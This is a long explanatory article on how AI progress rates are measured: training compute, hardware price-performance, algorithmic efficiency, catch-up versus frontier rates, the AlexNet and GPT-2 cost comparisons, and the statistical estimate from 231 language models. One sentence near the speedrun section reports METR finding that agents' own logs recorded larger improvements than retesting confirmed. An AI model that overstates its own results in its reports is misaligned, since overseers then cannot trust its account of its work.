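# AI growth rates quoted as multiples per year, and why efficiency gains in frontier models are hard to measure

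## What a growth rate per year measures

Researchers, companies and governments often describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a growth rate. They say, for instance, that the computing used for the largest models grows fivefold each year, or that a new model needs only a third of the computing that last year's model needed for the same test score. These figures measure different quantities, including arithmetic operations, dollars, test points and hours of human work, so comparing them requires knowing what each one measures.

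Most of the rates concern computing, or "compute". The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs, and inference is running the finished model to produce answers. The unit of compute for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. By convention, the count covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial data and other research.

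Published growth rates can differ widely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by roughly 2 to 6 times per year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development, was published six months later and gives a range of 3 to 60 times. Both describe the quantity in nearly the same words, as a fall in the compute required for a given level of performance.

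The ranges differ because they draw on different estimates. Bengio and colleagues rely on a single study from 2024. Barnett's range starts at a 2024 estimate of threefold a year, which is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the main training run. It ends near the 60-fold estimate in Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which is based on models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. Each range reports its sources fairly, but a reader who sees only the numbers can't tell that they cover different years and different stages of training.

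The gap matters for policies such as the one Barnett examines, in which a government forbids training runs above a certain size. At 3 times a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. At 60 times a year, that takes 20 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration without additional chips or staff. The acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulated cases overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

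### Converting one rate into another

A quantity that grows by a multiple *m* every year is *m*ᵗ times its starting size after *t* years. Setting *m*ᵗ equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time, which in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*. For a multiple of 5, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months.

| Yearly multiple | Increase in one year | Doubling time | Growth over five years | Compute still needed after a year, if the multiple is a gain in efficiency |
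|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 25% | 37 months | 3.1 times | 80% |
| 3 | 200% | 7.6 months | 243 times | 33% |
| 5 | 400% | 5.2 months | 3,125 times | 20% |
| 6 | 500% | 4.6 months | 7,776 times | 17% |
| 10 | 900% | 3.6 months | 100,000 times | 10% |

Growth rates quoted as percentages are easy to misread. An increase of 500% is a factor of 6, because the original amount is still there, while "500% of last year's level" is a factor of 5. If the two are confused, the error compounds to a factor of 2.5 after five years. A rate also needs a stated period. Growth of 25% a quarter compounds to 1.25⁴, or 2.4 times a year, which means doubling in about nine months. Someone who mistakes it for a yearly rate will expect doubling to take three years. Percentage reductions are also easy to misread. A model that is 25% more efficient needs 20% less compute, and a saving of "over 99%" may mean a factor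 of 101 or of 1,000.

"Twice as fast" is easy to misread when growth is quoted as a yearly multiple. Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step up multiplies by the same number, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. A line twice as steep halves the doubling time, which squares the yearly multiple. Twice as fast as 3 times a year is therefore 9 times a year, though a casual reader would say 6. Specialists make this mistake too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the improvement in hardware at about 1.5 times a year, then says that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier of 2012 fell at about twice that rate, "that is 3x per year". Twice the rate would be 1.5², or 2.25 times a year, and over a decade the two readings differ by a factor of almost 18.

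Some scores cannot be used to calculate a growth multiple. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one number. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the step between them looks like a gain of 15%. Had Epoch chosen 30 and 50, the same step would look like 67%. Because the scale has no natural zero, only differences between scores and comparisons between slopes are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first models that reason step by step before answering appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that ability. The first trend is 2.3 times as steep as the second, but this does not mean that models become 2.3 times more capable every year.

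The index has no true zero, so a gain in score can be expressed as a multiple only by converting it to a quantity that does have one. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete. If that relationship still held, a gain of 14 points per year would mean that models could complete tasks about seven times longer each year, though that multiple would describe task length rather than the score.

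### A curve that shifts to the left

Efficiency is easiest to define with a graph of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Training the same kind of model with more compute improves performance, so the curve rises. A better training method or cleaner data reduces the compute needed to reach each level of performance, which shifts the curve to the left. Anson Ho of Epoch AI uses this graph to define the efficiency gain as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. If last year's method needed 9×10²⁵ FLOP for a certain score and this year's needs 3×10²⁵, the gain is 3.

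The same shift can also be measured vertically, as the improvement in the model a developer gets for the same spending. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the horizontal change the access effect, since more people can afford a given performance, and the vertical change the performance effect. The two effects can differ greatly in size. Where the curve is nearly flat, a tenfold efficiency gain may add only a point or two to a score. Bengio and colleagues first describe the factor of 2 to 6 as a reduction in the compute needed for equivalent performance, but a page later as a "performance gain" of 2–6x per year. The first description fits the definition of efficiency. The second would mean that models with a fixed budget score several times higher every year, which does not follow from the first.

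In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used the compute-equivalent gain to express a vertical improvement in units of compute. They took a model trained with compute *C*, measured its performance after an enhancement, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and estimated the training compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to perform as well. The gain is *C′*/*C*, so if the enhanced model performs like an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

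The measured efficiency gain depends heavily on the test. For InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that learned from human examples and preferences, Davidson and colleagues found a gain of more than 3,900-fold at following instructions, more than 130-fold on some other language tests, and none on many more. The 3,900-fold figure is accurate for one skill but isn't useful as a description of the whole model. The gain also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho gives the example of image classifiers for which the time it takes the required compute to halve varies by up to a factor of ten depending on the target accuracy.

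Ho raises another difficulty in the same note. Efficiency gains can be measured by how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a 2024 model, or by how much less the methods of 2024 need to match a 2020 model. People use the two measures interchangeably, but they agree only if the old and new curves of performance against the logarithm of compute are parallel. In an invented example, the old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁰ FLOP, and the new method gains 12. With 10²⁵ FLOP, the old method scores 50 points and the new one 60. The old method would need 10 times more compute to score 60, but the new one would need only about 6.8 times less to score 50.

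- Scaling the old method up to 60 points takes 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the gain 10.
- Scaling the new method down to 50 points takes about 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, which makes the gain 6.8.

Neither figure is wrong. Measured the first way, the gain would be only 2.5 at 10²² FLOP and about 25 at 10²⁷. Efficiency gains that change with the amount of compute are called scale-dependent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) therefore treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, and any single multiplier as that function's value at one point. A developer who trains larger models each year, with no new ideas, can thus appear to become more efficient every year.

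Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the cumulative efficiency gain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the simplest case, in which better methods halve the compute needed for a fixed result every year, so effective compute doubles every year even with the same hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Larger training runs contributed a factor of 300,000, and efficiency gains contributed the remaining factor of 25. Like any efficiency gain, growth in effective compute depends on how performance is measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute limits in regulation, gives the example of a model with four times the effective compute of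 GPT-4 as measured by prediction error on unseen text, and that multiple could be different on another measure.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's figure of 60× per year is a catch-up rate, which describes how quickly others can reproduce what the leaders have already done. For each level of performance, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast that minimum fell. The method needs only release dates, test scores and compute estimates.

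A separate question is how far better methods advance the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute with this question in mind. They compare the methods of 2018 with the models of 2012 scaled up to the same ability, using more compute, parameters and data, some tuning, and "nothing more clever than that". But nobody trained those scaled-up models. As Ho observes in his essay for Epoch AI, we can't tell from records of past releases what GPT-4 would have become with ten times the compute and the techniques of its own time. Researchers have to extrapolate from smaller experiments or rely on statistical assumptions.

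Catching up can be much faster than moving the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, using 3% of its training compute. By the usual accounting, that is a more than 30-fold efficiency gain, but that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also requires a larger model to copy from, which a laboratory at the frontier doesn't have.

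The appropriate rate depends on the question. Barnett wants to know when small, unmonitored groups of chips could produce a dangerous model, so the catch-up rate is the natural choice. But the historical catch-up rate may be too high for Barnett's scenario, because it comes from years when the leaders kept releasing stronger models that others could learn from. A working ban would stop those releases.

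### Training compute, hardware and software

A rate may also mix several inputs. Pilz and colleagues explain that the number of operations a dollar buys depends on hardware, and the performance those operations produce depends on software. Software progress here means efficiency gains from better algorithms, data or training methods, which many researchers call algorithmic progress. A fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance reflects only software progress, while a fall in the dollar cost reflects hardware progress as well.

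According to figures collected by Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold drop. If hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, it cuts the cost by a factor of 4 over four years. If better algorithms halve the required compute every nine months, they cut it by a further factor of about 40. Together, these give a 160-fold drop, reasonably close to the actual one. The cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 per year, but quoting that figure as algorithmic progress would overstate the progress by roughly 40%, because it includes hardware gains.

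Training compute is the best-documented input for the largest models. Bengio and colleagues put its growth at about 5 times a year, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still gave the same figure for frontier language models since 2020, a ten-thousandfold increase in all. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 4 to 6 times a year, far narrower than any available for software. The figure is an average over several years, though, and Ho remarked in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

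Hardware improves more slowly. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% and a doubling time of 1.7 years. It grew at 6% a year until mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Calculating the rate from only the first and last quarters, instead of fitting a trend to all twelve, gives about 40% a year. The series uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, so the gain on a real training run may differ.

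If training compute grows 5 times a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, spending on a frontier run must grow about 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI separately reports that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Most of the growth in training compute therefore comes from larger budgets. Chip sales limit how long training compute can keep growing this fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, so if both trends continued, the largest run's share of new chips would double every year.

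The growth rates of independent inputs can be multiplied together. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year for effective compute. The growth of training compute already includes hardware and investment, so multiplying it by hardware progress again would count that progress twice. With the newer figure of 5 for training compute, and 2 to 6 for software, effective compute at the frontier grows by 10 to 30 times a year. Almost all of that range comes from the software estimate. Using Scher's figure of 60 for software would give 300, but that product has no clear meaning because it combines the compute growth of leading developers with the efficiency gains of those who follow them.

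## Training cost for a fixed score: AlexNet and GPT-2

Software is the most uncertain of these inputs. The most direct way to measure its progress is to choose an old result, reach it again with current methods, and compare the training costs. Two models used as targets are AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks, and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019.

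### AlexNet with a forty-fourth of the compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown compared how much compute some 15 later designs needed to match AlexNet's score on ImageNet. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the photographs. They trained most of the later designs from scratch with public code until each one reached that score. Training compute is the operations per photograph, times the number of photographs in the training set, times the number of passes through the set. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per photograph. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, according to its developers. That is about 22 times fewer passes with half the operations in each, or 44 times less training compute.

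Some later designs needed more compute than AlexNet to reach its score. VGG-11, a more accurate network, needed 38% more. The trend follows only the model that needed the least compute at each date.

A factor of 44 is 2 to the power 5.46, so the required compute halved 5.46 times in seven years, or once every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months, and others have quoted that figure ever since. Halving every 16 months means efficiency grows 2^(12/16), or 1.68, times a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) still uses 16 months, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, started from 1.68 to make his own, higher estimate.

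Small decisions about training can change the measured efficiency gain substantially. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final score after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for reducing the learning rate in every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold, though the networks' final accuracy hardly changed.

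The halving time also depends on the task. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier, halved every 17 months. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which is a halving every six months.

### Nine months or sixteen

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed for image classification halves every nine months, using the same ImageNet photographs. They retrained nothing. For *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* they collected published results for more than a hundred classifiers and fitted a statistical model in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. The compute term is

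*C* = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(training compute).

A later publication date therefore works like extra compute. Doubling compute raises *C* by α_compute × ln 2, and each year raises it by α_year, so better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years. With the fitted values of 0.154 and 0.159, this is 8.1 months. Averaging over many resampled versions of the data gives 8.95 months, or a factor of 2.5 per year.

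The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, which is equivalent to yearly multiples from 10.4 down to 1.4. The older figure of 16 months is well inside that interval, so the two studies are compatible, though mostly because the second is so imprecise.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons why their central estimate gives a shorter halving time than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Early designs can reach it with only a little more compute, so later ones save less. In Erdil and Besiroglu's data, the halving time falls from 7.7 months for a classifier whose first guess is right 60% of the time to 0.67 months for one at 88%. But AlexNet scores about 63% on that measure, and their data give less than eight months at both 60% and 70%, so an easy target can't explain the 16-month estimate.

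The other reason is that Hernandez and Brown ran the old design in modern software, so their AlexNet also benefited from later improvements. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded such re-implementations. Their concern is mainly with faster software libraries, which shorten a training run but barely change the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown probably come closer to the reason when they remark that their copy of AlexNet seems to have started training from better initial values than the original did. A stronger AlexNet makes the improvement in later models look smaller.

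### GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, maintains nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) compares the cost of training a model with nanochat to the cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours. At a rental price of $8 an hour per processor, that comes to $43,008. On 29 January 2026, nanochat trained a slightly better model in 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost $73 at $24 an hour for all eight.

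"Better" here means a higher score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 and the nanochat model scored 0.2585. The ratio of the two costs is 589, which Karpathy rounds to 600. A 600-fold fall is about 9.2 halvings, so over seven years the cost halved about every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. The match with Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months is a coincidence, because their figure is for operations rather than dollars.

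In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a way to split the factor of 600. By "learning algorithms" he means the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it. By "optimization" he means getting more work out of the same chips.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's factor | Yearly multiple over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
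| Learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Optimization | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| All four together | 600 | 2.49 |

Byrnes's split is a guess, and many other sets of four numbers also multiply to 600. The hardware factor has some support, since it compounds Epoch AI's estimate of 30% a year over seven years. He chose the other three to see whether the total could fit his view that learning algorithms have improved fairly slowly since the Transformer. He writes that he didn't check the details and isn't an expert on the subject.

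### The same comparison in FLOP

Using cheaper chips or keeping them busier lowers the dollar cost of training but not the FLOP required. The nanochat *Leaderboard* records 4.33×10¹⁹ FLOP for the January run. OpenAI published too little about GPT-2 for an exact count, but a standard approximation, which Lu also uses, is that training compute equals 6 × parameters × tokens (the word fragments the model reads in training). GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) cites Karpathy's estimate of 100 billion training tokens. That gives 9×10²⁰ FLOP.

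Compute then falls only 21-fold over seven years, or by a factor of 1.5 a year, and halves every 19 months instead of every nine. Gundlach thinks the amount of training could be three times larger or smaller than his estimate, which gives a range of 1.3 to 1.8 a year, still well below 2.5.

This also provides a rough check on Byrnes's guess. His factors for learning algorithms and data imply a 40-fold fall in FLOP, about twice the central estimate but within the uncertainty. The remaining factor of 28 in the dollar cost has to come from hardware and how well developers use it. Gundlach calculates that the price of an operation at a chip's peak speed fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. If so, running chips closer to that peak would have to account for the remaining factor of 2.6.

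### Records for GPT-2-class models

The $73 run didn't hold the record for long. When Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025, it took about 12 hours to slightly outperform GPT-2, according to *nanochat* by the software developer Simon Willison. The later times come from the nanochat leaderboard.

| Date | Training time | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 12 hours | $288 | First version |
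| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | Techniques from an older contest, the nanoGPT speedrun |
| 2 February 2026 | 2.91 hours | $70 | Faster, less precise arithmetic |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 hours | $66 | More text per training step |
| 3 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 | A different collection of training text |
| 9 March 2026 | 1.80 hours | $43 | Changes that an automated AI research system found |

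At $43, the training cost has fallen about a thousandfold since 2019. The rate of decline would have been 2.1 times a year if calculated in October, and by March it was 2.7. Both figures are averages over roughly seven years, yet five months of work on one small project raised the rate by more than a quarter.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest that has run since 2024, rewards the fastest training of a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants all use eight H100 chips and train until the model's prediction error on a fixed collection of text falls to a set level. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the 77 records up to March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup in 22 months.

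That is nominally 6.5 times a year, but the contest began with an old design, and the early contestants mostly added techniques that other researchers had already published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and only 1.6 to ideas that originated in the speedrun. The time was already down to three minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). It fell by another factor of 2.1 by March 2026, or 1.9 times a year.

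Gundlach uses the speedrun to represent all progress after GPT-2 and spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019, which gives 1.6 times a year in FLOP. He gets about 2.2 after adding a rough estimate for better training text and better use of it, which the contest rules hold fixed. A separate analysis by Parker Whitfill also finds 1.6 to 1.7 times a year in FLOP, although its total speedup since 2019, measured in time on the same hardware, is 707-fold. The same contest therefore gives a rate of 6.5, 1.9 or 1.6 times a year, depending on the starting date and the unit.

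AI systems now produce some of these gains. The March nanochat record came entirely from changes that an automated system found on a model half as deep. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They used 14,000 chip-hours on about 10,000 runs and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. In a later Prime Intellect experiment without internet access, newer models such as Claude Fable 5 did far better than the rest, but every technique that worked resembled something in the existing literature.

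Some reported gains are noise. In July, METR (2026) had agents start from a March record for the speedrun, then retested their best programs. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real improvements, though smaller than those recorded in their own logs.

### Tuning to one target

This is about as direct as measurement of a past result can be. Anyone can repeat Karpathy's run for $73, and nobody has to estimate the score of a model that was never trained. The answer is still a little uncertain because identical runs end with different scores. Karpathy repeated the record run of 3 March seven times, and the average score beat GPT-2's, but three of the seven models scored below it.

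A more serious problem is that the two models were trained with different aims. OpenAI trained GPT-2 years before researchers combined these 22 tests into the CORE score, so it wasn't trying to reach a particular score as cheaply as possible. nanochat's developers know the score they need and adjust the model's size and training length to just pass it. They also train it largely on educational material, which is closer to the tests than the web pages used to train GPT-2. These differences raise the measured gain without necessarily making it cheaper to train a model for some other purpose.

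Later developers also know what works. OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2 over ten months, changing its design along the way, and then trained it again from scratch with the final design. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the second attempt, two months later, took a fifth of the compute. That is equivalent to halving the compute every 25 days, but much of the saving came from not having to work through the earlier designs, and some came from the game itself no longer changing.

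The comparison also leaves out the cost of finding the improvements. METR interviewed two prolific speedrun contestants and estimates that each 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of skilled work, worth about $2,400. Halving the training time takes about 69 such speedups, or over $160,000 of labour, and saves less than a minute on eight chips. The $43,000 for GPT-2 likewise excludes OpenAI's experiments, so neither figure in the comparison is the full cost of developing the model.

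The January nanochat run was also much smaller than frontier runs, using less than one ten-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Some speedrun techniques carry over to much larger models. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters that originated in the contest, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other techniques probably don't carry over, and Gundlach reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects some to fail at larger scale. Karpathy found that one setting he had tuned on a smaller model was wrong even at GPT-2's modest size.

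Some biases make progress look slower. Hernandez and Brown did little tuning, and the later networks in their comparison were built for high final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. More importantly, nobody can measure the compute needed to match a result until someone has achieved it, so the 44-fold gain excludes whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. For example, they suggest that an early game-playing network from DeepMind might have needed 1,000 times more compute to play Go as well as the company's later AlphaGo. They therefore think 44 may greatly understate the progress in image classification over those years.

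## Threefold a year: a statistical estimate from 231 language models

Retraining a model to match AlexNet or GPT-2 gives a rate for one target at a time. Another approach is to collect published results for many models and estimate statistically how much less compute the later ones needed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) for models from 2012 to 2023, with a method similar to the one Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image classifiers. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3.

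Threefold a year is the most quoted rate of software progress, and Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calls its source "the canonical paper". The estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text.

Ho and colleagues gathered results for over 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran the tests themselves for 25. For 231 models, they had all the information they needed: a score, a publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The main analysis used at most three models per paper, so that a few papers with many results wouldn't dominate.

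The score measures how well a model predicts text in three standard collections, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss at that point is −ln *p*. The model's loss is the average over the whole text, and lower is better. A loss of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among 20 tokens, because its perplexity, e raised to the loss, is about 20. Researchers have reported perplexity for many years, which makes it possible to compare models from 2012 with those from 2023.

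### From a scaling law to a yearly multiple

The analysis starts from a scaling law published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model that accompanied it:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error due to limited model size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these errors shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

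Ho and colleagues added the calendar. In their augmented scaling law, both errors also shrink with the publication date *Y*, counted from a reference year *Y*₀:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α_param) × e^(−α_year × (*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B*/*D*^β_data) × e^(−β_year × (*Y* − *Y*₀))

A later date therefore has the same effect as more parameters and more data. The researchers fitted this formula to the models' scores, with separate values of *A* and *B* for each text collection. They set *E* to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it.

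The yearly multiple follows from the four fitted exponents.

- For parameters, α_year is 0.004 and α_param is 0.068. A year of progress is worth as much as multiplying *N* by e^(0.004/0.068), or 1.06.
- For data, β_year is 0.036 and β_data is 0.040. A year of progress is worth as much as multiplying *D* by e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.46.

Since training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, multiplying their yearly rates gives 2.6 times a year, or a halving every 8.7 months. The median across many resamples of the data is 8.4 months, or 2.7 times a year.

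The data don't support the conclusion that nearly all the progress came from learning more from each token. The estimated exponents imply this if taken literally, but the 95% intervals for α_year and β_year both include zero. In the resampled data, one estimate tends to be high when the other is low, so their combined effect is better determined than either alone.

### Larger models contributed more than better methods

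At this rate, methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues compare this with roughly million-fold growth in training compute, based on an earlier estimate that it doubled every six months. (Nine years of such doublings would give about 260,000-fold growth, still far more than 22,000.) Multiplying their two figures gives 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute, and training compute accounts for 58% of it on a logarithmic scale.

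They warn that no comparison in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. The extrapolation also treats every improvement as equally useful at every size of training run. Some gains depend on the size of the run, and Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month figure is mostly an artifact of ignoring this.

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between pairs of models using Shapley values, a technique from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The calculation replaces the older model's size, data and methods with the newer model's in every possible order, then averages the improvement from each replacement. A few of the pairs show the pattern:

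| Older model | Newer model | Larger model and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM (an improved recurrent network), 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all the pairs they examined, scale accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and methods for 5–40%. The share due to methods fell over time, but this doesn't mean methods improved more slowly. Epoch AI, where several members of the team worked, attributes the change to faster growth in compute from about 2018. When Ho and colleagues let the rate of progress change in a given year, they found no clear slowdown for any year from 2016 to 2020.

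### Software as the residual

The dataset doesn't record how good each developer's methods were. The formula accounts for parameters and training data, and the calendar trend captures any improvement they don't explain. Economists measure productivity in a similar way, as the growth in output left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Such a residual includes the effect of everything missing from the formula, as well as any error in the terms it contains.

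One such influence is the choice of training text. In an experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Their estimate of a year's progress corresponds to a cut of about 10%, so this change would look like almost four years of progress. They expect the problem to affect only a small number of their models. Another influence is the growing amount of preceding text that models can use when predicting the next token. They roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from this was 10–60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress.

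Errors in the assumed return to compute can change the residual even more. In an invented example, ten times more compute adds 10 points to a score, and the best score rises by 10.8 points in a year. Effective compute must then have grown about 12-fold, because 10^1.08 is about 12. If training compute grew 4-fold, software contributed the remaining factor of 3.

Suppose an analyst underestimates the return to compute by 20%, believing that ten times more compute adds only 8 points. The same 10.8-point rise then seems to require 22 times more effective compute. Dividing by 4 leaves a factor of 5.6 for software. If the analyst instead overestimates the return by 25%, effective compute seems to have grown 7.3-fold, which leaves only 1.8 for software. The observed scores and the growth in training compute are the same in all three cases.

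Ho and colleagues had to estimate the return to compute and the rate of progress from the same records. The two effects are hard to separate because later models were usually both larger and better designed.

### From 5–14 months to 2–22 months

The uncertainty also depends on the choice of formula. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its score from the others. The best versions performed almost equally well. Their preferred version had an average squared error of 0.0486, against 0.0485 for a more complicated one.

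Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published a revised version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. The abstract still gives a halving time of about eight months, but the interval around it widened from 5–14 months to 2–22 months. The two intervals aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only the preferred formula while the second pools results from many formulas.

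| Version and formula | Central halving time | Interval | Equivalent yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months (95%) | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Preprint, ten best formulas | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months (95%) | 2.9 (1.6–256) |
| Conference, preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 months (90%) | 3.9 (2.1–12) |
| Conference, pooled formulas | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 months (90%) | 3.0 (1.4–133) |

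The preferred formula's central estimate rose from 2.7 times a year in the preprint to 3.9 in the conference version. The headline rate hardly changed because the conference version based it on the pooled estimate. Much of the apparent loss of precision also comes from pooling, since the preprint's ten best formulas already gave a very wide interval.

In an appendix to his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year, which he says is wider than the original because it uses updated data. These multiples correspond to halving times of 22 and 2 months, so the interval matches the one in the conference abstract. The upper end is sensitive to rounding, because a halving time of 1.7 months means 133 times a year, but rounding it to 2 months lowers the multiple to 64. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the very short halving times. Ho also says that Parker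 Whitfill of MIT found an error in the study's code, but that it didn't change the numbers very much.

The estimate also depends on how training data is counted. The main analysis counts each dataset once, even if the model read it several times. In the preprint, counting every token read shortened the central halving time to 3.5 months, or an elevenfold gain a year. But that analysis excluded about 90 models for which the number of passes through the data was unknown. When Ho and colleagues included those models and assumed one pass for each, the halving time was 9.1 months.

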